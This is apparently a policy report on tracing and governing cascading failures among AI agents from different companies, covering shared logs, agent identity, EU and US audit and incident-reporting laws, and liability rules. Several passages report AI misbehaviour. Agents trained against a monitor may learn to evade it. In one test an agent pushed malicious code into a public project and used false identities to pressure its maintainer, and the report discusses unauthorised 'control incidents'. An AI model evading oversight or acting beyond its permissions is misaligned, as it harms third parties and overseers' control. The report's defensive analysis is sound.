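Synchronised clocks would let investigators put the events in order. C's log seems to show the cooling going off 90 seconds before A made any request, as if C had acted on its own. Once an investigator knows that the entries concern the same task, they can tell that C's clock is at least 92 seconds slow, because C cannot have finished before B sent the instruction at 17:00:12. Smaller errors are harder to detect, and in automated trading even a one-second difference could hide which program acted first.

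The logs also need to show what each agent handed over. Reid and colleagues recommend recording both the message and how the receiving agent interpreted it. Here, such a record might show that the words "essential sites" reached C intact, but that the grid company meant hospitals and the data centres that serve them, while C's company meant only hospitals. The remedy would then be a common definition. Structured forms do not remove this problem, because a field such as "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things at different companies.

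A record of authority shows what an agent was permitted to do when it acted. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start and closes a deal above the new one. If only the purchase were logged, it would look like an ordinary order.

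Finally, investigators need to know which agent acted. If forty copies of B share one account, C's log cannot show which copy sent the instruction. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy a lasting identifier, linked to a named person who is responsible for it. They consider the technology mature enough for this within a single company. Between companies, each side must also be able to verify the other's identifiers.

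Companies may not trust one another's logs, since anyone could alter an entry after a failure. Each company can sign its entries with a cryptographic mark that only it can produce but anyone can check. A signature proves only that the company vouched for the record, not that the event happened. But if B signs an instruction that spares the data centre and C signs a received version that does not, investigators can start by examining what happened between B's sending the instruction and C's recording it.

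Even complete records may not reveal a single cause. Suppose fifty brokers switch cooling back on at 17:30, and the surge overloads the grid. Each broker acted reasonably, and the overload came from all fifty restarting at once. The logs would still help prevent a repeat, for example by showing that the brokers should stagger their restarts, but they would be less useful for assigning fault.

An agent's own explanation is no substitute for such records. The Observer article warns that a model asked why it did something may give a plausible but misleading answer. Reid and colleagues say that the reasoning a model writes out as it works may also not match what it then does. They still consider that reasoning one of the best available clues, so it is worth logging alongside the actions.

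### Who can make the records fit together?

What must be recorded depends on how much governance the companies share. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers, from a single owner to no common authority, which differ in the basis for trust and in who can connect the records.

| Tier | Example | Basis for trust | Who can connect the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | A company's own IT help-desk agents | The company knows every agent | The company |
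| Federated governance | Different sellers' pricing agents in one online marketplace | A shared agreement | The participants together, or the marketplace operator |
| Open environment | A shopping agent that meets an unknown seller's agent online | Verification, or nothing | Nobody, unless both sides have adopted the same standards |

The cooling example belongs to the federated tier if all three companies have agreed to common rules. If B had found C through a public directory and had no information about C's owner, the example would belong to an open environment. A company can also change tiers without noticing. For instance, a customer-service chatbot designed for people becomes part of a system with several owners as soon as a customer sends an agent to talk to it.

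Reid and colleagues identify gaps that neither individual companies nor voluntary alliances can close, though they do not recommend policies. The most important gap for tracing failures is that nobody has the standing to issue identities to agents across the open internet. A commercial platform can identify its own agents but has no incentive to identify anyone else's. The closest precedent is Let's Encrypt, a now almost universal service that issues free certificates so browsers can verify websites. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to provide a similar service for agents, but none has taken this on.

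Revoking an identity is also difficult, because without a central issuer there is no reliable way to tell everyone that it is no longer valid. Current systems work around this by making credentials expire quickly, which is poorly suited to agents that run for months. A single owner can also hold many identities. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly 90 agents each.

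The other gaps concern halting a cascade across several operators, sharing what companies learn from failures they discover internally, and harms to which nobody made a decisive contribution. Large vendors may also adopt incompatible identity systems, which would leave a broker using one vendor's agents unable to verify a contractor using another's.

Markets may supply some of what is missing. The Observer article says companies have a reason to resist records of handovers, since these can also be used to assign blame, but it predicts that large buyers will demand such records from their vendors before regulators do. Insurers and buyers did this for aircraft maintenance. The grid company in the example could make the use of its task numbers a condition of the broker's contract, and require the broker to do the same with contractors. That would not work in an open environment, where there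 may be no contract, or for small customers with little bargaining power.

### What the laws require

| Law | Records | Access | Audit of safety practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Authorities can request logs | No annual independent audit like the one in Illinois |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit reports, kept while the model is deployed plus five years | Auditors see the materials they reasonably need; the state sees a redacted report | Every year from 2028, by an independent auditor |
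| California AB 1405 | No duty to log what AI systems do | No general right of access | Sets rules for auditors, but does not make companies hire one |

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify dangerous situations and significant changes, and support monitoring of the system in use. The EU has postponed these duties, among others, to December 2027 or later. Article 12 lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result, but not for infrastructure or any other use.

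Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection laws, provide otherwise. Organisations that use the systems have a similar duty, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*. Authorities can request a provider's logs under Article 21.

In the cooling example, the Act might cover agent A as a safety component of the grid, but probably not agent C, which controls air conditioning. Even if the Act covered all three agents, Article 12 would not require a shared task number or a record of handovers. The record would also be complete only until the first company deleted its logs. If C's company deleted its entries after six months and the investigation began in the seventh, nobody could establish what C received.

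The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models with annual revenues above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, according to the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signature. The auditor reports on any significant departures and on the company's internal controls, and the company publishes a redacted copy within 30 days. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

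These audits would do little to help trace an ordinary cascade. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The cooling failure would probably fall outside this definition, whatever it cost. The audits are more relevant to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, because the framework must cover a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

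California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, regulates AI auditors. The state must set up a public register by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the AI audits the law covers, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, SB 813, establishes how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that California's and New York's existing laws for developers of the most powerful models do not require independent audits.

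### Privacy, cost and independence

Records of handovers can contain information that companies want to protect, such as prices, customers' names and medical details. Reid and colleagues describe one safeguard, in which agents work with placeholders and separate software inserts the real values only for recipients entitled to them. Logs could use the same placeholders. Companies could also keep the full messages themselves and share only the task number, the time and a digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the message. After a failure, an investigator could obtain the full message and recalculate the code to check that nobody had changed the message.

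This protects the contents, but task numbers and times alone could still reveal who trades with whom and how often. Access to shared logs therefore needs limits too. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on site and forbid them from copying documents. Such rules may be reasonable for an audit of one company, but they would hinder an investigator who needs to compare three companies' logs.

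Storage should be affordable if the law focuses on recording handovers. If a company's agents make a million handovers a day and each entry takes 2 kilobytes, six months of records would fill about 364 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Full transcripts of 200 kilobytes each would need about 36 terabytes, and video from a fleet of cars would need far more. A government could require companies to keep handover records for years and bulkier data for a shorter time, and to preserve everything once a serious failure occurs.

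Interpreting the logs may cost more than storing them. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers tools to search and visualise logs, then testing whether they can reconstruct what happened in a sample of completed tasks. A regulator could run the same exercise across several companies to check, before a failure occurs, whether their records can be combined to reconstruct events.

A more serious objection to the audit laws is that companies choose and pay their own auditors. The Illinois law bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. California's summary describes a ban on auditors seeking or accepting a job with the audited company while working on the audit. An earlier draft would have extended the ban to 12 months afterwards. A government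 could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself and charging companies a fee.

Independent auditors also need standards to audit against. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft of AB 1405 premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards, and warned that a register without clear standards would cause inconsistent audits and distrust. A supporter of the bill argued that businesses could not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI systems. That comparison partly supports the Chamber, since financial auditors follow detailed common standards. Experts rated outside audits of AI highly, but assumed companies would implement them well.

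### Watching while it happens

Even with perfect logs, investigators can explain a fast cascade only afterwards, unless someone monitors the logs live. The steep fall in the 2010 stock market crash lasted less than five minutes, and regulators took almost five months to report their full findings. Records can help prevent the next crash, but stopping one already under way requires an automatic response.

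Slower failures give people more time to act. If the data centre takes 20 minutes to overheat, an alarm in the first five minutes could give staff time to restore the cooling. But if each company watched only its own agents, staff might not notice, for example, that several brokers were switching off cooling in the same district at once. Reid and colleagues therefore propose shared monitoring that combines data from all participants.

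Live monitoring also has weaknesses. People who must approve a constant stream of requests tend to approve them by reflex, so Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see how many the reviewers catch. They also warn that agents trained to satisfy a monitor may learn to evade it, and advise developers not to use the monitor's scores in training.

Someone also has to run the monitoring. A marketplace operator is well placed to do this, but on the open internet nobody sees enough of the traffic. For electricity, a government could give the job to the grid operator, which already monitors the network in real time.

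## Does incident reporting prevent the next cascade?

Incident reporting can keep a known failure from happening again, but a report to an authority will rarely stop a cascade that is already under way. The best evidence comes from aviation, where regulators had the power to act on what they learned. The newer AI reporting laws mostly require reports only after serious harm, and few cover near misses or failures that arise between systems.

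### How a report prevents a repeat

Incident reporting begins when someone notices a failure and reports it to an authority. The authority compares the report with those from other organisations, warns anyone exposed to the same danger and, if necessary, changes the rules.

Suppose twenty hospitals use the same ordering agent, which sends every order twice when the stock database is slow. Each hospital has a 5% chance a year of running into the fault. If each learns only from its own failure, about eight will have suffered it after ten years. If the first hospital reports it and the other nineteen fix it promptly, only that hospital will have. For this to work, the first hospital has to recognise the fault, the authority has to know who else uses the agent, and the others have to act.

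A single organisation cannot compare incident reports across firms on its own. If five firms each report a seemingly trivial ten-minute delay, only someone who reads all five reports can see that the firms depend on the same small supplier.

An urgent warning is instead meant to get others to disconnect or switch to a backup immediately. Many cascades spread too fast for this to work. No report could have kept pace with the 2010 stock market crash, and even under a 24-hour deadline, Amazon could have sent its first notice after most of its 2025 outage was over. A warning is more useful when the danger spreads over days, as it might if an attacker altered a software tool that many firms' agents use.

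An urgent warning needs only a few facts, such as which component is failing and what to disconnect, and it should go directly to dependent firms as well as to the authority. A report meant to prevent repeats must identify the cause, which may take weeks. A rule that requires both in one document will delay the warning.

### Aviation's two channels

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

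The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) afterwards required pilots to keep their last assigned altitude until they reach a charted part of the route. In 1976 it set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, controllers and others report mistakes in confidence. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports and alerts whoever can correct a hazard. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

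Confidential reporting supplements mandatory reporting by revealing mistakes that nobody else would have noticed. Operators must still immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, of accidents and certain serious incidents, because these events are too serious for reporting to be optional.

Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, navigation and training also improved, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from reporting. The new altitude rule followed a crash investigation, not a confidential report. The United near miss is still strong evidence for sharing, because the missing information was specific and another airline needed it within weeks.

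The confidential system now receives around 100,000 reports a year. NASA cautions that these counts do not measure how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to report. Reports may rise because there is more danger or because people trust the system more.

Incident reporting may be harder to apply to AI than to aviation. A pilot usually notices a near miss, but an AI agent's operator may not. Pilots also gain personal protection by reporting, whereas at an AI company the decision to report is often made by managers who may see only the drawbacks. A confidential channel for individual employees would be closer to the aviation model than one for companies alone.

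### Crash reports from driverless cars

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, such as those that killed someone or put someone in hospital, but NHTSA extended this to five days in 2025. Companies report many less serious crashes monthly.

These reports have led to repairs. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after 22 reports of Waymo cars hitting objects such as gates and chains or apparently breaking traffic rules. Waymo updated its software and in 2025 formally recalled about 1,200 cars. Because the cars shared software, one correction could remove the fault from the whole fleet.

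But the usefulness of mandatory reports depends on which facts companies include. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its early crash reports and agreed in 2024 to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Video of the crash let officials check the company's account.

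The number of reports is a poor measure of a company's safety. If company A reports 60 crashes over 40 million miles and company B reports 10 over 2 million, A's rate is 1.5 per million miles and B's is 5. Even these rates would mislead if A's cars recorded every bump and B's did not, or if B drove on busier streets. When NHTSA published its first figures for driver-assistance systems in 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes, but it also had many such cars on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically.

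The reporting trigger matters even more for cascades. A rule that requires reports only after a crash misses a fleet that stops without hitting anything, as most of Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout. A better trigger for such failures would be the number of vehicles stuck at once, or any delay to an emergency service.

### The legal duties compared

Several European and American laws could apply to a failure of autonomous systems. NIS2 is the EU's cybersecurity directive for sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing, and DORA is its regulation on digital resilience in finance. Both apply whether or not AI was involved.

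| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights law; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most capable models) | Serious incident, as above | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
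| NIS2 | Incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | National cybersecurity response team or authority | Voluntary |
| DORA | Major IT incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, normally within 24 hours of noticing it; later reports follow | Financial supervisor | Voluntary, for significant cyber threats |
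| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Similar to California's |

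Article 73 will have little effect before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus also postponed the Article 6 rules that decide which systems are high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. So even if Article 73 formally kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, it has hardly any systems to cover yet. National authorities are preparing anyway, and Spain's AI supervisor has published a guide to reporting serious incidents, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*.

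The EU AI Act's duty to report incidents already applies to the most capable models. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) writes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to European AI regulators. Herbosch argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases.

The word "irreversible" leaves a large gap in Article 73's coverage of cascades. Engineers restored Amazon's services within about a day. If an AI system had caused the same outage, its provider could argue that the disruption was serious but reversible, and that Article 73 required a report only if the outage had caused a death or another listed harm. Reporting under NIS2 does not depend on whether the disruption is irreversible. Organizations must also indicate within 24 hours whether the incident could affect other countries, and the national response team must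 reply to this early warning within a day where possible.

The EU's cybersecurity and financial rules therefore suit an ordinary cascade better than its AI law does. But a report under these rules may not identify which AI model or agent was involved, so an authority could miss a fault common to banks, hospitals and power companies. Adding a few questions about AI to the existing forms might achieve more than a separate form with a longer deadline.

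The American laws address a narrower danger. California defines critical safety incidents mainly as deaths or injuries caused by stolen or uncontrolled frontier models, and harm from catastrophic risks. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, even if nobody is injured, when the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A grid failure caused by several less capable agents would probably not count.

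### One system, one event

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the European Commission's draft guidelines for Article 73 for assuming that one system causes an incident through one occurrence. Neither assumption holds in a cascade. In the cooling example, the agents of the grid company, the broker and the contractor each completed their tasks, so each provider could honestly conclude that its own system had not malfunctioned.

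Under the proposal, the guidelines would recognise that unexpected behaviour can come from interactions between systems, cover harm that builds up over several occurrences, and give users, researchers and whistleblowers a way to report. This reporting route would help when the people harmed can see a failure that no provider recognises as its own.

The Act gives some support to the first part, because its definition of a serious incident includes malfunctions that lead to harm "directly or indirectly". But the normal 15-day limit relies on a provider being able to establish a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. After a failure involving three companies, perhaps only an authority with all their records could establish that link. The guidelines could call for providers to report a serious failure in which their system took part, even if the system worked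 as designed. Authorities could then file all reports of the same failure under one incident number.

It is harder to write a reporting duty that covers cumulative harm. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite German fuel prices, which rose after sellers' pricing programs began reacting to one another. No single day's price change was an obvious incident, so it is unclear when a deadline would start or which seller should report. A competition authority that monitors the whole market is better placed to find such a pattern.

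The Commission does not appear to have adopted the proposed fix. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* lists new EU guidance from summer 2026 on risk classification, general-purpose models and transparency, but none on serious incidents. Guidelines also can't remove the word "irreversible" from the Act, because that would take new legislation.

### Control incidents

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. It introduces the term "control incident" for significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take and that break the limits or human oversight its operator imposed, such as moving physical equipment without authorisation or making unauthorised payments. It defines a near miss as an event that came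 close to being a control incident.

This differs from the usual meaning of a near miss, which is a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes July 2026 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. Under the US definition, significant actions like these would still be control incidents because the agents had already crossed the limits. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for products in ordinary use.

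The final three practices summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* concern reporting. Companies should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those other than its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their response teams. After making any legally required reports, they should voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about incidents and near misses. They should also share information publicly. Sharing with affected parties could limit a cascade, because a firm that knows which credentials an agent stole can revoke them.

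Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The playbook tells developers to notify victims, but this practice is voluntary, and victims have no new right to the information and no way to enforce notification.

The definition also leaves out many cascades. NIST, NSA and CISA count an action as instructed even if an attacker's hidden instructions caused it, so agents misled by a poisoned tool would not cause a control incident. Neither would trading programs that crash a market together while following their instructions. These exclusions make sense if the aim is to find out when agents depart from their tasks. To prevent cascades, a government needs a second category for harmful interactions between agents that follow their instructions.

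### Deciding what to do with a warning

A warning is of little use if the organisations that receive it have no compatible plans for responding. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm, through tests and limits on release, and give little attention to how organisations would respond together if prevention failed. The policies set out what would make each company tighten its own safeguards, but give others little basis for planning around its decisions.

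Mengesha attributes this partly to companies having to pay for precautions that mostly benefit others. Companies also like to keep their plans vague to preserve their freedom in dealing with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty makes cooperation worse. In experimental games about climate change, players who did not know where the catastrophic threshold was stopped investing enough to avoid it, even when they wanted to cooperate.

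The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had committed. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts, such as three hospitals planning to move their systems to the same backup data centre when it has room for only one of them.

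Other fields already use parts of this approach. International health rules require governments to escalate warnings within fixed times, and the nuclear industry has a standard scale for describing incidents, so people don't have to debate what "serious" means during an emergency. AI failures are less uniform, however, and a library of scenarios could miss the one that occurs. Companies might also file impressive plans they can't carry out. Mengesha suggests bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act. The registry is still an untried proposal, though, and drills would be needed to test the plans.

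### Twenty-four countries

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assesses how far 24 countries have prepared for risks from advanced AI. Researchers searched laws, official announcements and other public documents for evidence on 130 points, then used what they found to place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. They describe the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

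| Arrangement | Countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 of 24 |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 of 24 |
| Disclosure and transparency reports | 10 of 24 |
| Independent verification and continued review | More than 40% |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | Around 40% |
| Public participation and AI literacy | Nearly 40% |
| Agents' permissions and traceability | Around a third |
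| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
| Incident and near-miss reporting | 6 of 24 |
| Registration, activity audits and detection of anomalies | 6 of 24 |
| Division of legal responsibilities | Around a quarter |
| Limits on deployment and permissions | 5 of 24 |

Countries have made more progress on writing standards and monitoring risks than on collecting reports and acting on them. To reach the second tier for incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of handling at least one specific incident since 2024. Its reporting does not need to cover near misses. A country can even reach the top tier without near-miss reporting if officials have responded to an incident listed in a public database. So fewer than six countries may be able to learn from near misses.

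The assessment may also understate preparation for cascades. It excludes general cybersecurity rules that do not mention AI, which would leave out NIS2 and DORA. A country with an excellent confidential system might miss the second tier because it publishes no record of individual cases. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that failing to find evidence of an arrangement does not prove it is absent. The assessment could also overstate preparation, because documents can show that a reporting channel exists without showing whether anyone uses it or learns from it. The sample is not random, so the shares are not worldwide estimates.

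### Overload, silence and lawsuits

A broader duty would bring in more reports than staff can study. If an authority receives 1,000 reports a week and each analyst can assess 50, it needs 20 analysts. Common forms would let software group reports by shared supplier, model or tool before anyone reads them. Participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop, attended by more than 400 people, recommended common reporting formats and consistent terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

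Eurasia Review proposes a short record that any country could use. It would describe the agent's assignment and tools, the action that went beyond them, the evidence, how staff detected and contained it, the effect on others, and the conditions for resuming work. For cascades, the record should also name the other systems involved and their suppliers. Regulators could receive details that would help an attacker, and the public could receive a summary. Eurasia Review also warns that requirements only the largest laboratories can afford would leave smaller ones less able to find and share failures.

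Under-reporting is harder to fix, because an authority can't count incidents it never hears about. Penalties help only if another source reveals the omission, as video did with Cruise. Reports from customers, employees and dependent companies can also reveal omissions. If twelve customers report losing a service and its supplier reports nothing, the authority can question the supplier.

Companies also fear that an honest report will be used as evidence against them. National Law Review expects the voluntary US practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. It advises companies to have lawyers direct incident investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal protections. That advice is sensible for the company, but it could keep the most useful findings from others that run the same system.

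Some laws already reduce companies' fear of reporting incidents. Under NIS2, notifying an authority does not in itself increase a company's liability, and California exempts incident reports from public records requests. But protection that is too broad would leave injured people unable to prove what happened. Under US aviation law, nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, but courts can still hear the facts its investigators gathered. A similar rule for AI could protect a company's report and analysis while leaving its logs available to the people it harmed.

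## Who should pay when several systems cause harm together?

Liability law determines who pays for a failure, and therefore who has a financial reason to prevent one. When agents from several companies cause harm together, the firm that could most easily have prevented it may pay only a fraction of the damage, or nothing if the victims can't prove its role in the harm. Holding each responsible firm liable for the whole loss can restore the incentive, but less reliably than it seems.

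### Four rules for deciding who pays

In the earlier cooling example, a grid company's agent sent a request to a broker's agent, which passed it to a contractor's agent. The contractor's agent then switched off the cooling at a data centre that a hospital relied on. Suppose this delays a patient's treatment and the patient suffers a lasting injury.

| Rule | Who pays | In the cooling example |
|---|---|---|
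| Negligence | Anyone whose lack of reasonable care caused the harm | The patient shows that the broker should have checked which sites were essential |
| Strict liability | Whoever carries out a specified risky activity, however carefully | A law makes the grid company pay for any injury that its automated power cuts cause |
| Product liability | The maker of a defective product | The patient shows that one of the agents was less safe than people are entitled to expect |
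| Joint and several liability | Any one of the liable parties, for the whole loss | The patient collects everything from the broker, which can then claim from the others |

Keith (2026) explains in *Panel* that a negligence claim generally has four elements: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. Product liability can be strict, as in the EU, where the victim has to prove a defect but not carelessness. Joint and several liability determines how much each party may have to pay once a court has found it liable on some other ground.

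### Why a chain of agents strains these rules

Product liability works best when a manufacturer chooses its parts in advance. Srinivasan, writing on the blog of the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, points out that an agent may instead pick another company's agent while it is working, so no person chose the combination. A court would have to decide whether the first agent's developer had "assembled" a product that included the second agent, although the developer may never have heard of it.

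The rule that employers are liable for their employees' actions has a similar weakness, because it depends on someone having authorised the work. US law is simpler when only one agent is involved. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an influential summary of American agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so a company can't claim that its agent acted for itself. But the contractor's agent was the contractor's tool, and the grid company may not have known it was involved.

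Negligence is hard to establish when every company was reasonably careful. In the cooling example, the harm came from two companies using "essential sites" in different senses, and a court might find that neither could reasonably have been expected to notice. Strict liability removes the need to prove negligence, but lawmakers have to decide beforehand whose activity it covers. If they name the grid company, the patient's claim becomes simple, though the company may have had little influence over the contractor.

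Joint and several liability spares victims from proving how much each firm contributed. They must still prove that a firm is liable, and the firm that pays needs evidence of the other firms' part in the harm to recover money from them. Both tasks depend on records of how the agents interacted, which companies often don't keep in a form that can be matched with other companies' records.

### What each firm has a reason to prevent

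Suppose three firms' agents have a 10% chance of together causing a $90 million loss, and only one of the firms could prevent it, by spending $4 million. The expected loss is $9 million, so the precaution saves $5 million on average. Whether the firm takes it depends on how much of the loss it expects to bear.

| If the loss happens, the firm that could prevent it | Its expected cost without the precaution | Does it act? |
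|---|---|---|
| Pays a third | $3 million | No |
| Pays everything and recovers nothing | $9 million | Yes |
| Pays everything, then recovers two-thirds from the others | $3 million | No |
| Pays everything, then recovers one-third from the others | $6 million | Yes |
| Has a one-in-three chance of paying everything | $3 million | No |
| Pays half, because a court finds it most at fault | $4.5 million | Yes |
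| Owes everything but has only $20 million | $2 million | No |

The first two rows illustrate the usual argument for joint and several liability. Preventing the loss saves a firm money if it may have to pay the whole amount, but costs more than it saves if the firm would pay only a third.

The firm's right to claim against the other two weakens that argument. If it can count on recovering their full shares, its expected cost falls back to $3 million. It will act only if it expects to recover less than $50 million of the $60 million that the others owe. That expectation is often realistic, because the others may be abroad, insolvent or willing to fight for years. But this means joint liability improves the firm's incentive most when it is hard to recover money from the others.

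Joint liability also leaves the total bill unchanged. If victims are equally likely to pursue any of the three firms, each again expects to pay $3 million. The two firms that can't prevent the loss would each expect to save that amount if it never happened, so they could each pay $1 million towards the precaution and all three would gain. In practice, victims will tend to pursue the richest firm, which helps if that firm can prevent the loss itself. Otherwise it has to persuade the firm that can. Such bargains are possible between companies with a contract, but not between companies whose agents first meet during a task.

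Dividing the loss by fault is more promising than dividing it equally. The firm in the example could take a $4 million precaution against a $9 million expected loss, and it will take it if it expects to bear more than four-ninths of the loss. A court might well assign it that much for neglecting the precaution, but only if someone can show what the firm could have done.

Srinivasan's options for lawmakers include joint and several liability, liability divided by fault, and a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. The presumption would give that developer a reason to choose partners carefully and keep records that might clear it. It would work less well if the developer is a small company and the flaw is in a large supplier's model.

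Contracts can shift the loss to someone who can't prevent it. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). If the provider could prevent a loss by spending $4 million and the customer could not prevent it at all, such a term removes the provider's incentive to prevent it.

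### What current laws and proposals cover

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Bars the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers new products from 9 December 2026, but many countries are late | Makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective software, including AI, without proof of fault |
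| EU AI Liability Directive | Proposed in 2022, withdrawn in 2025 | Would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault led to harm by its AI |
| US AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced on 1 October 2026, still a bill on 9 November | Would make companies liable for some hacking by AI agents |

Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, nobody who developed, modified or used an AI may argue in defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The rule may have changed little in practice, since the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which such a defence had succeeded. Its main example was a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it gave about a fare. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay about $812.

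Opponents of AB 316 feared that it would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI behaved. The final text therefore still lets defendants argue about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. This is fair to defendants, but it doesn't settle who is liable when harm passes through a chain of systems, because the broker can still blame the contractor's AI even though it can no longer blame its own.

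The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires a court assessing whether a product is defective to consider the foreseeable effects of other products likely to be used with it, including through a connection. A product that becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection could also count as defective, which gives drone makers a reason to plan for network failures. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects in the updates it supplies.

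Several provisions of the directive help victims of a failure with many causes:

- Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.
- A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim because a third party also contributed, or exclude its liability by contract.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, was likely. The court then presumes it unless the company disproves it.
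- Courts presume a defect if a company withholds relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, or if the product lacks logging that the law requires.

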